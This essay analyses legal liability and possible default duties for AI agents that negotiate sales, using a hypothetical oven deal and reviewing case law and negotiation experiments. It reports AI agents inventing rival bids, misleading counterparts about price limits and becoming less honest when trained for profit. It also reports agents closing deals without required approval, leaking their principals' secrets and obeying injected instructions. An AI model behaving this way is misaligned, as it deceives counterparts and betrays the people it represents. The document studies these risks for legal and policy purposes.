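The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has enacted. Under section 14, two electronic agents, or one electronic agent and a person, can make a contract even if no human on the automated side reviewed it. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. If the dealer's agent writes "Deal, $8,000" at three in the morning, the dealer has probably sold the oven. But section 14 only covers how contracts are formed, not lies told during the negotiation.

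When a human agent lies, American courts often turn to the 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Section 7.08 makes a principal liable for an agent's misrepresentation if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that the other side reasonably believed the agent spoke for the principal. The principal need not have known about the lie. However, a comment elsewhere in the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense. Its statements are the user's own, like those on a printed price list, but there is no separate agent whose dishonest intent the law could attribute to the user.

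UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's output. If they haven't, the output is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The official guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, all of which point to the dealer. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not normally excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

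The optional Article 8 protects a party whose system did something the party could not reasonably have expected, but only if the other side knew or should have known that the party didn't expect it. This would help a dealer whose agent sold the oven for $85 instead of $8,500, but not one whose agent invented a rival bid, because the owner could not have known that the dealer didn't expect the lie.

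A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a case about an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. He paid about C$1,640 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy excluded applications made after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that set out the policy.

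Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling gives little idea of how much care would have been enough.

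### Whose knowledge counts?

Section 5.03 of the Restatement treats a principal as knowing what its human agents know, or have reason to know, if the fact is material to those agents' duties. This settles one version of **the silent fault (move 3)**. Suppose the dealer's technician found and recorded the defective burner, but neither the dealer nor the AI agent opened the file. Testing ovens is the technician's job, so in law the dealer knows about the burner, and nobody has to decide what the AI agent "knew". Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly in 1996 that an organization may be treated as knowing what it should have filed and looked up.

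A person can be treated as knowing a fact without being dishonest. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew that it had a history of subsidence, but his agent didn't know this and recommended the bungalow to the buyers. The courts found no fraud, and the trial judge remarked that two innocent states of mind don't add up to a dishonest one. AI negotiators will often create this situation. The dealer knows that there is no rival bid but doesn't know about the message, and the law doesn't recognize the agent that wrote the message as having a mind.

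In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer instead. B2C2's software traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, and its order book nearly emptied. B2C2's program had a fallback price for such conditions of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system accepted this price on behalf of customers whose positions it was automatically closing. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

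Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. The judges held, four to one, that the test was what Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, knew at any time from writing it to the trades. He had not set the fallback price to exploit someone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

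The majority's approach depended on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it did only what its code specified. A language model has no comparable programmer. The engineers who trained it knew nothing about the oven, and the dealer may have written only one sentence of instructions. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and put into operation, but left the question to judges.

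### Section 278 and the word "persons"

The German dispute is about the word "persons" in section 278 of the Civil Code, which makes a party responsible for the fault of persons it uses to perform its obligations, as if the fault were its own. This rule made a shop liable in 1911 for an employee's carelessness with the linoleum. If a human salesperson invented the $9,000 bid, the dealer would be liable even if it had chosen and supervised that person well.

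Software isn't a person, so on the usual view the dealer answers only for its own fault in choosing, configuring or monitoring the agent. Gunther Teubner and other scholars would apply section 278 by analogy, because otherwise a firm could avoid liability by replacing its sales staff with software. Opponents reply that only somebody who could have behaved better can be at fault. They can also point to section 280, which already requires the dealer to disprove its own fault.

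That reversed burden only narrows the gap. A dealer that proves it tested its agent carefully escapes liability for its own fault but would still be liable under section 278. A court that accepted the analogy could ask whether a human salesperson who did the same thing would have been at fault, as one who invented a bid obviously would be.

### A lie nobody ordered

Suppose the dealer's only instruction was "Get a good price", and the agent made up the $9,000 bid by itself. The owner paid $9,100 but would otherwise have settled at $8,150, and now wants the $950 difference back.

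If liability depends on what the dealer intended, the owner probably loses, because the dealer just wanted a good price, as every seller does. However, recklessness is enough for fraud, so the owner could win by showing that the dealer had seen the agent invent bids before and kept using it. The owner would also have a good case if the dealer read the transcript before the sale and kept quiet. But this gives dealers a bad incentive, because they are safest if they never read the transcripts.

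The owner has a much better claim if liability depends on what the agent represented. American contract law generally lets a party undo a contract induced by a material misrepresentation, even an innocent one. English law tolerates hard bargaining but is also strict about misrepresentation. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement led to a contract owes damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. The dealer had never heard of the bid, so it could hardly prove that it believed the bid was real. The owner might still struggle to show a loss if the oven was worth $9,100.

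The result is less certain if liability depends on whether the dealer took reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose that the agent invents a bid in 1 percent of sales, that each lie costs a buyer $950, and that stopping the agent from mentioning unrecorded bids costs $500. Over 40 sales the expected harm is $380, so the dealer may reasonably skip the precaution. Over 400 sales it is $3,800, and skipping the precaution is careless. Under this test, a buyer could recover for the same lie from a dealer with 400 sales but not from one with 40.

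| The dealer's conduct | What did the dealer intend? | What did the agent represent? | Did the dealer take reasonable care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote "Get a good price" and never tested the agent | Not liable | Liable | Probably liable if it sells many ovens |
| Knew that the agent had invented bids before | Probably liable, as reckless | Liable | Liable |
| Tested the agent and limited it to recorded bids, but it lied anyway | Not liable | Liable | Probably not liable |

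To decide compensation for the invented rival (move 1), it seems best to ask what the agent represented. The dealer chose the agent, kept the extra $950 and can check its own list of bids, while the owner cannot check anything. But a dealer that tried to prevent the lie does not deserve punitive damages.

None of the three questions works as well for the stalled talks (move 4). If the dealer ordered the delay, the dealer's intention is bad enough. But if the agent started asking endless questions on its own, it may have said nothing false, and a careful dealer might not have foreseen the problem. The owner would need a duty about how talks are conducted, like the one in labor law.

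### Judging AI by objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts deal with an AI program's conduct without having to find that it has actual intentions. Courts could either presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design, maintain and use it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Contract law already does something similar when it judges a party's intention by outward conduct.

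Their main argument is that legal tests of what people actually thought often exist to protect liberty. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people who feared liability for honest mistakes would speak too little. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and is not silenced by fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin add that people should not owe less care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

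The essay applies its proposal to defamation and copyright, not to bargaining. When an agent tells a lie nobody ordered, the proposal's two tests, ascribed intention and reasonable care, can give different results. A fake bid foreseeably makes the buyer pay more, so a court that ascribed intention could hold even a careful dealer liable for fraud, while a court that asked about reasonable care would not. The essay recommends ascribing intention "where necessary", but it also recommends a reasonableness test where the law would require knowledge or purpose from a human. Fraud has such a requirement, which suggests that the more lenient reasonableness test would apply.

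One objection is that liability would limit the dealer's liberty, even if its agent has none. A dealer that had to pay for every mistake its agent made might restrict the agent to stock phrases, and buyers would lose useful answers about whether an oven fits their kitchen. This objection is weak for claims about rival bids, because the agent can avoid mentioning them.

A more practical objection is that outsiders struggle to prove negligence. In 2023 the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care. The judge also relied on the error warnings the journalist had seen. Air Canada, by contrast, was held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy. A notice that "AI can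 make mistakes" should not help the dealer much either, since the owner cannot verify another restaurant's offer.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. This might work for stalling, where the complaint is entirely about the agent's purpose, but the owner would need good records of what the agent did.

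### The FTC's position

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that AI agents "have wills and desires of their own" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He compared them to a hammer, whose user should suffer the consequences. He also said that in many incidents where companies had reported agents breaking loose, the audit trails showed that somebody had instructed them.

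These remarks were about hacking incidents and did not set a rule for bargaining. The policy statement the FTC proposed in summer 2026 concerns state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful output. The hammer comparison fits a dealer that tells its agent to stall, but it fits the invented bid less well, because there the dealer asked only for a good price.

The FTC, however, doesn't have to show that a firm told its agent to lie. Under its long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, whatever the firm intended. This comes close to judging the firm by what its agent represented. The restaurant owner cannot sue under the FTC Act, although the FTC has sometimes acted to protect small businesses.

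Other statutes do require intent. The main federal hacking law covers people who "intentionally" access a computer. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts also doubt that American law covers rogue agents, at a time when the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

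### Proving bad faith from records

The owner has the messages from one conversation, while the dealer has its instructions to the agent and usually the messages from all its other negotiations. The developer may have server logs, test results and the exact version of the model. In an American lawsuit, the owner can demand relevant records from the dealer before trial and subpoena the developer's. German courts can order a party to produce documents, but the owner has no comparable general right to search the dealer's files.

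An explicit instruction such as "Keep the restaurant talking until Friday" leaves little doubt about what the dealer intended. If the dealer wrote only "Get a good price", a log might show that the agent searched the list of bids, found none and then claimed to have an offer of $9,000, which would prove that the claim had no basis. Any reasoning the model wrote out is less reliable evidence, because it may not match the process that produced its answer.

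Bad faith can be easier to detect across many negotiations than in a single conversation. Suppose the agent mentioned rival offers in 60 of 200 negotiations, but the dealer's records contain only four such offers. One invented bid could be a glitch, but the dealer should have noticed 56. Stalling can be detected in a similar way. If 10 percent of the dealer's talks normally last more than a week, about four of 40 talks held during the competitor's sale should have lasted that long. If 30 did, a judge would have good reason to suspect that the delays were deliberate, much as the labor board infers purpose from an employer's conduct as a whole. The dealer could reply that buyers were waiting to compare prices.

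A court could also have an expert run the same model a thousand times with the same instructions and count how often it invents bids, an experiment that is impossible with a human salesperson. If invented bids appeared in 12 percent of the runs, a short test before the sale would probably have exposed the problem. But the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time of the trial.

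Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator, expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push firms into keeping unalterable logs of who authorized a task, with what permissions and limits. Whether firms have reason to keep such logs depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the owner must prove that the dealer meant to deceive, the dealer is better off with few records, but if the dealer must disprove its own fault, as in Germany, it needs them. American judges can penalize a party that destroys records to keep them from an opponent, but routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit is usually safe.

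### Dividing the loss between dealer and developer

If the owner recovers the $950 from the dealer, the dealer may try to recover it from the firm that developed the agent. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, and in practice the contract between the two firms often decides them. Suppose the dealer pays the developer $50 a month and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, or $600. If 100 buyers each recover $950, the dealer owes $95,000 and can pass on less than 1 percent of it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

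The owner would find it hard to sue the developer directly, because the two have no contract and American product liability law mostly excludes purely financial loss. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a restaurant that overpaid for an oven.

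Some American decisions allow claims against the supplier of a system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said that more than 100 employers had rejected him sued Workday, whose software screened their applicants. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated hiring decisions to it. In 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. The reasoning relies on the wording of employment statutes, so it may not extend to sales negotiations, but a developer that runs the whole negotiation for the dealer is in a similar position.

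The FTC has become more cautious about acting against suppliers of AI tools. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It set the order aside on December 22, 2025, which according to Holland & Knight (2026) was part of a shift away from restricting AI tools merely because somebody could misuse them. The agency still promised to pursue "actors that use AI to violate the law", as quoted in JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*.

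Rytr's case is more like that of a developer whose customer orders a lie than that of the dealer who asked only for a good price, because in the dealer's case the deception came from the model. Ayres and Balkin would make each firm's duty depend on its role, since one company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third offer it to users. If the developer trained the agent to maximize prices and never checked whether it lied, the developer should bear much of the loss. A dealer that fine-tuned an open model itself would be solely responsible. If a model tends to invent bids, only its developer can fix that for all its customers at once, though the dealer is the only one that knows which bids are real.

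## How do AI agents treat the other side in practice?

In experiments, AI agents often mislead each other about their price limits, and training one small model for profit made it less honest. Agents gain little from being told to be ruthless, but a stronger model gets noticeably better deals. Most of this evidence comes from simulations or from colleagues trading cheap goods, so it is a better guide to how agents tend to behave than to how much someone like a restaurant owner would lose.

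### Misleading claims about limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the false limit (move 2). Two copies of the same model haggled over a household item such as a bag of rice or a can of tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and wrote a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. Each agent knew its own limit. In some versions it also knew the other's limit, and in others only the range that limit could fall in.

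The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran each version 80 times per model. GPT-5.2 then graded how truthful the agents had been about their own limits, using the scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Some agents went further and made false claims. In one bargain, an Opus seller misstated its costs twice and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one, a large gap for goods worth at most $5.

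A ban on lies alone would therefore miss much of the misleading conduct, though how much depends on which model does the grading. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 but classified more statements as outright lies. If a regulator screened transcripts with AI, its choice of model would determine how strict the rule was.

Agents didn't profit from misleading the other side. The side that knew less usually got the better price. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers kept about 70 percent of the surplus. In roughly two thirds of the bargains, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's real limit, and its ignorance had the same effect as committing to a tough position. The informed side opened more softly and conceded more. An owner's agent that didn't know the dealer's $6,800 limit might open at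 $6,000 and end up paying less than one that did.

The owner shouldn't count on this effect. A smaller model that the researchers used for training did not show it, and each model bargained only with copies of itself. A better negotiator might well learn to use the information it has.

The experiment also doesn't test **the silent fault (move 3)**, because rice has no hidden faults. The closest evidence is a single listing in Project Deal, Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings. The agent selling the broken folding bike volunteered that it "needs a little TLC", and the buyer's agent used the worn tires and faulty latch to bargain the price down. But the bike's owner was selling to colleagues, who would have found out about the faults.

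### What training for profit does

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They rewarded it only for its own share of the surplus, not for deception.

Training the model as a seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by as much as 0.72. In the oven sale, a 47 percent shift would cost the owner about $1,270. With the method that raised prices more, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers typically lost money by agreeing. Training the model as a buyer moved prices almost as far the other way and lowered its honesty score less.

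When a model was trained to play both sides of a negotiation, prices tilted toward sellers and more talks failed, which destroyed up to 14 percent of the available surplus. The model did not settle on fair splits, even though an unfair split gave it no overall gain.

A duty of truthfulness would cover only some of this. In one example, the trained and untrained models wrote nearly identical pleasantries, but the trained model's offers went past the other side's limit. The researchers also blocked the messages so that agents saw only prices. Trained buyers then lost nearly all of their advantage, so they had gained it through what they wrote. Trained sellers still got higher prices, though they closed very few deals. The sellers' method was closer to **the unexplained offer (move 6)** than to lying.

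These results all come from one small model with its reasoning switched off. They show that training for profit can make a model less honest without anyone intending it, but not that the same would happen to a large commercial model whose developer also trains it to be honest.

### Does ruthlessness pay?

In Project Deal, telling an agent to be tough had no clear effect on prices. Some participants tried it, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the gain shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

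The agents could follow instructions. When a participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent played one who wiped away tears while haggling. But participants chose their own instructions, so the aggressive agents may have differed from the others in ways the statistical analysis could not adjust for.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, deliberately varied its agents' instructions. Employees at six offices, 201 in all according to Colliander, each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also care whether everyone got a book they liked. It later reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions.

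Ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus helped six times as much, so a dealer would have more reason to buy a better model than to tell its agent to be ruthless. But the agents were swapping books, which leaves less room for ruthlessness than haggling over thousands of dollars. A small gain for the ruthless side also doesn't prove that the other side lost little.

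The agents' main handicap was how little they knew about the people they represented. After the short chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its client 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This helps explain why the researchers suggested testing whether an agent has understood its client.

Pressure was more effective in the largest experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. Colliander gives a later count of more than 180,000. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the contest compared instructions rather than models.

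Another model scored the instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Agents that were hard on the other side lost deals. Warm agents reached more, which gave them better overall results in the lease and job talks, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another. But among the talks that ended in a deal, warm agents took less for themselves and dominant agents took more. The title of MIT Sloan's announcement of the results, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, is therefore only half right.

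In the oven sale, the dealer makes $1,350 by selling at the midpoint price of $8,150, and $2,400 by selling at $9,200. Holding out for $9,200 is more profitable if the dealer keeps more than about 56 percent of the buyers who would have accepted the midpoint. Only buyers without alternatives will stay and pay, so pressure would work best with the Friday deadline (move 7), when the owner has no time to look elsewhere.

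Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the effects of warmth and dominance separately and did not test how the two combine. A warm agent that never concedes might keep more buyers than a cold one, and is probably what a dealer would want.

Some contestants' agents also used prompt injection, which is text in a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction. One tried to use it to get private information from the other side's agent. None of the seven moves covers this, because a human restaurant owner would only find such a message odd, whereas an owner represented by an AI agent could lose a secret without ever seeing the message.

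### Agents that give their own side away

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how well AI agents protect the people they represent. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, turns five duties that American agency law imposes on human agents into checks that a program can run on the record of a negotiation.

| Duty to the principal | What the program looks for | Example from the oven sale |
|---|---|---|
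| Loyalty | A deal worse than the principal's current limit | The dealer's agent sells for $6,700 |
| Obedience | A deal or document that needed approval and didn't have it | The dealer wanted to approve any price under $7,500, and the agent agrees to $7,000 without asking |
| Confidentiality | The limit, a sensitive fact or a bargaining weakness in a message to the other side | The owner's agent mentions that the restaurant must reopen on Friday |
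| Candor | A request to approve an amount the other side hasn't offered | The agent asks the dealer to approve $8,000 when the owner has offered $7,600 |
| Diligence | A failure to escalate when an institution refuses to move | The owner's agent accepts the dealer's "final offer" without asking for a manager |

The program detects leaked secrets by searching the messages for distinctive strings, such as an account balance or a diagnosis, so it does not have to infer what the agent intended. It counts the limit as leaked only if the figure appears with words such as "the lowest we can accept", so offering that price is not in itself a breach.

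The benchmark has 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills and private sales, each in seven versions. The counterpart is also a program. It cooperates in one version, and in the others it tries a tactic such as a very low opening offer, a false deadline or an injected instruction. If the agent states its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stays there. If the agent reveals a weakness such as a deadline, the program concedes at most half of what the agent could otherwise have gained.

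To check that the test could be passed, Liu wrote a careful scripted agent. It reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality in 92 percent of the scenarios, and captured 70 percent of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent captured none of the gain.

The 17 open-weight models did worse. Their success rates on the same measure ranged from 6 to 75 percent, and 48 percent of their 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. All but one revealed their price limit more often than they accepted a price beyond it. Some revealed it in 2 percent of the talks, and one revealed it in 80 percent. The models followed injected instructions in 5 to 57 percent of the talks that contained them, and one disclosed a passport number and home address to satisfy a fictitious compliance check.

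Invented deadlines and rules barely affected the success rate, but refusing to move reduced it by 9 percentage points on average. When an institution on the other side claimed its offer was final, the agents asked for someone more senior in only 56 percent of the talks, although they always had that option. An owner's agent would therefore be better protected against a fake deadline than against a dealer who refuses to move.

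These results don't measure honesty toward the other side. Liu designed a way to grade false claims but didn't apply it here, so a model could get a perfect score while inventing a rival (move 1). The bargaining models in the grocery experiment misled the other side about their limits, while many of Liu's models revealed theirs.

Instructions may not be enough to fix this. Liu tested remedies on only one model, and adding a checklist of duties to its instructions made no significant difference. Code designed to block unauthorized deals stopped nearly all of them, but the leaks continued because the code did not check messages.

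The counterpart in this benchmark exploits a leak more aggressively than current AI agents seem to, so the losses are close to the worst that openly stating a limit would cause. The models tested had at most about 120 billion parameters, and most ran with reasoning turned off. The benchmark did not test the commercial models that a dealer would probably use.

### Worse deals that nobody notices

In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse deals, but the loss was hard to see. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. An Opus agent's price advantage was about 13 percent of the $20.05 average price when selling and 12 percent when buying. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid it up from $60, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and settled for $35. If a 13 percent gap held for an $8,150 oven,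 the weaker side would lose about $1,100, but nobody has tested whether the gap grows with the price.

Before Anthropic revealed which of the four runs was real, it showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. The restaurant owner would have less chance to spot the difference than these participants did, since the owner would see only one price.

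The group was small, and people may look harder at an $8,000 purchase than at a $12 one. The participants who got worse deals were outmatched, which isn't a breach of any duty. But the result matters for duties that are enforced only when someone complains, whether through a private lawsuit or, in labor law, a charge filed by a union or an employer. If people can't tell a good deal from a poor one when they see both, an unusually high price will seldom make them suspect a lie.

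The owner would discover some of the seven moves anyway. An owner with a useless gas line knows that the dealer withdrew, and a defective burner is obvious the first time somebody lights it. An owner who misses the competitor's sale may at least wonder about the endless questions. An owner deceived by the invented rival or the false limit has no such clue, because the oven works and the only harm is a higher price.

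Suppose the rival story earns the dealer an extra $950, and one deceived buyer in 20 finds out and recovers that amount. Each lie then costs the dealer $47.50 on average, so lying remains very profitable. To remove the profit, a court would have to award $19,000 in each case it heard, 20 times what the buyer lost.

Complaints may also depend more on an agent's manner than on its conduct. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, warm agents left a better impression on the AI agents they negotiated with. The contestants' agents also negotiated with 259 people, whose ratings were moderately correlated with the AI ratings (0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Warm agents took less from each deal, so they may have deserved the good impression. But a dealer could make its agent friendlier without changing its prices, and perhaps get fewer complaints.

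Anthropic found the gap between its models only by running the same market several times and assigning the agents at random. A single buyer or seller could not have done that, but a marketplace that hosts thousands of negotiations could, as could a regulator with access to the dealer's agent.

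## Which of these duties could be the default for AI negotiators?

A developer choosing default conduct for a negotiating agent could borrow from four bodies of law. All four would forbid the agent from inventing a rival bid, and none would do much to prevent a price rise just before the Friday deadline. They differ a lot in how they treat conduct that falls between these two cases.

- Honesty only combines the common law of fraud with the lawyers' rule. The agent may not state false facts or mislead with half-truths, but it may bluff about the dealer's limit and stay silent about most other things.
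- Honesty plus commercial standards moves the Uniform Commercial Code's definition of good faith forward into the negotiation.
- Disclosure and serious intent come from civil law. The agent must volunteer important facts, must not negotiate without meaning to deal, and must not leave for no good reason after leading the other side to count on a contract.
- Process duties come from labor law. The agent must answer offers, discuss and explain its own, and support certain claims on request. It never has to concede anything.

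| Move | Honesty only | Honesty plus commercial standards | Disclosure and serious intent | Process duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented rival | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2. False limit | Usually allowed | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed, unless the agent claims the dealer can't afford less |
| 3. Silent fault | Usually allowed unless the owner asks | Depends on the trade | Probably forbidden | Allowed unless the owner asks |
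| 4. Stalled talks | Allowed if the agent says nothing misleading | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 5. Gas line | Allowed if the encouragement was sincere | Probably forbidden without a good reason | Forbidden without a good reason | Evidence of bad faith |
| 6. Unexplained offer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Agent must discuss the price but may keep it |
| 7. Friday deadline | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

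### Where the candidates differ

Of these duties, only honesty plus commercial standards clearly rules out **the false limit (move 2)**, because its honesty requirement makes no exception for haggling. The dealer gives up little, since its agent can decline to discuss its limit. The rule would have to cover misleading statements as well as false ones, because the AI agents that bargained over groceries often misled each other without lying.

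A duty to disclose matters most for **the silent fault (move 3)**. If the parties split the apparent surplus evenly, an owner who doesn't know about the burner pays $8,150 for an oven worth $8,400 to the restaurant. An owner who knows pays $7,600, the midpoint between $6,800 and $8,400. The duty moves $550 from the dealer to the owner. It also prevents some sales that shouldn't happen. Under commercial standards, whether the dealer had to disclose the fault would depend on what other dealers do, and they may all keep quiet.

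A duty of honesty alone permits **the stalled talks (move 4)** as long as the agent says nothing misleading about the dealer's plans. A developer could state the stricter rule simply as a ban on negotiating when the principal doesn't intend to make a deal. An agent following that rule would refuse an instruction to keep the restaurant talking until Friday.

In **the gas line (move 5)**, the agent may have believed the sale would go through when it encouraged the owner to get the kitchen ready. If so, a duty of honesty doesn't help the owner, but the civil-law duty does. The agent can avoid most of the trouble by telling the owner not to spend anything until both sides have confirmed the sale.

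Process duties are the only ones that affect **the unexplained offer (move 6)**, and even they let the agent keep its price.

### Does anything catch the Friday deadline?

Some courts step in when a party exploits an emergency, but only in extreme cases. In a 1903 English case, two ships sheltering from bad weather were in danger of colliding, and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The court set the bargain aside and awarded him £200. American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts. In 1969 a New York court did so for a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. German law voids a contract if one party exploits the other's predicament to get something clearly disproportionate, and courts there usually look for a price of around twice the market value.

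**The Friday deadline (move 7)** would rarely reach that level. If similar ovens sell for $9,000 and a closed weekend would cost the restaurant $3,000, the owner might rationally pay up to $12,500 for this one, far below the $18,000 that would concern a German court.

A narrower rule would do more. The agent could keep any price it quotes open for, say, 24 hours, unless the dealer's costs change or the oven sells. Under American sales law, a merchant's signed promise to hold an offer open is already binding for up to three months, even if the buyer pays nothing for it. The default would have the agent make a short promise of this kind with every quote. If the agent changed its price, the logs would show both prices and when it quoted them.

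The rule doesn't protect an owner who mentions the Friday deadline before hearing a price. Dealers might also start with higher prices. The owner is safer with their own agent that doesn't mention the deadline.

### Applying and checking the duties

Honesty is the easiest duty to turn into instructions. A rule against mentioning unrecorded bids or costs takes one sentence, and a program can later compare the agent's claims with the records. The dealer gives up only what it would have gained by deceiving people. Honesty also works as a duty toward every kind of counterpart, because an AI agent that believes a fake bid is real makes the same costly mistake as a person.

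Commercial standards work best between companies in an established trade. They are much harder to apply to AI negotiators while there are still so few settled customs for them. Logs record what an agent wrote, but not whether it was reasonable. A disappointed buyer could call almost any firm offer unfair, and a cautious agent might give money away to avoid the accusation.

Under the French test, a party must disclose a fact if it is decisive and the other side is legitimately unaware of it. An agent can only guess whether a fact meets either condition. A simpler rule would have the agent disclose every recorded fault that costs more than, say, $100 to repair. An auditor could check its disclosures against the dealer's service file. The form of disclosure also has to suit the reader, because a person might miss the burner among 400 maintenance entries that an AI counterpart could sort through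 in seconds.

A duty to negotiate with serious intent places little burden on an honest negotiator, provided that the agent may still leave for a good reason, such as discovering a mistake. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* mentions an agent that bought its principal a snowboard the principal already owned. An agent that noticed such an error before closing the deal should be free to withdraw.

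Compliance with process duties is easy to check only in part. A log records whether the agent replied and gave a reason, but not whether it considered the offer seriously. The duty to explain is most useful to people in a continuing relationship, who can compare this year's reasons with last year's. It is also the easiest duty for a counterpart to abuse.

### Must an agent answer everyone?

An employer has a duty to bargain with one union, chosen by its employees. If the dealer's agent owed the same duty to everyone who wrote to it, it might have to answer 20 questions from each of 10,000 buyers' agents. At one cent per answer, that would cost $2,000, most of the $2,700 surplus from selling the oven.

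Truthful answers can also reveal the dealer's limit. Suppose a buyer guesses that the limit is between $6,000 and $9,500, and the agent must say truthfully whether the dealer would consider a given price. The buyer can narrow the range to about $27 with seven questions by asking about the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Allowing each buyer only three questions might not prevent this, because one buyer could pose as several.

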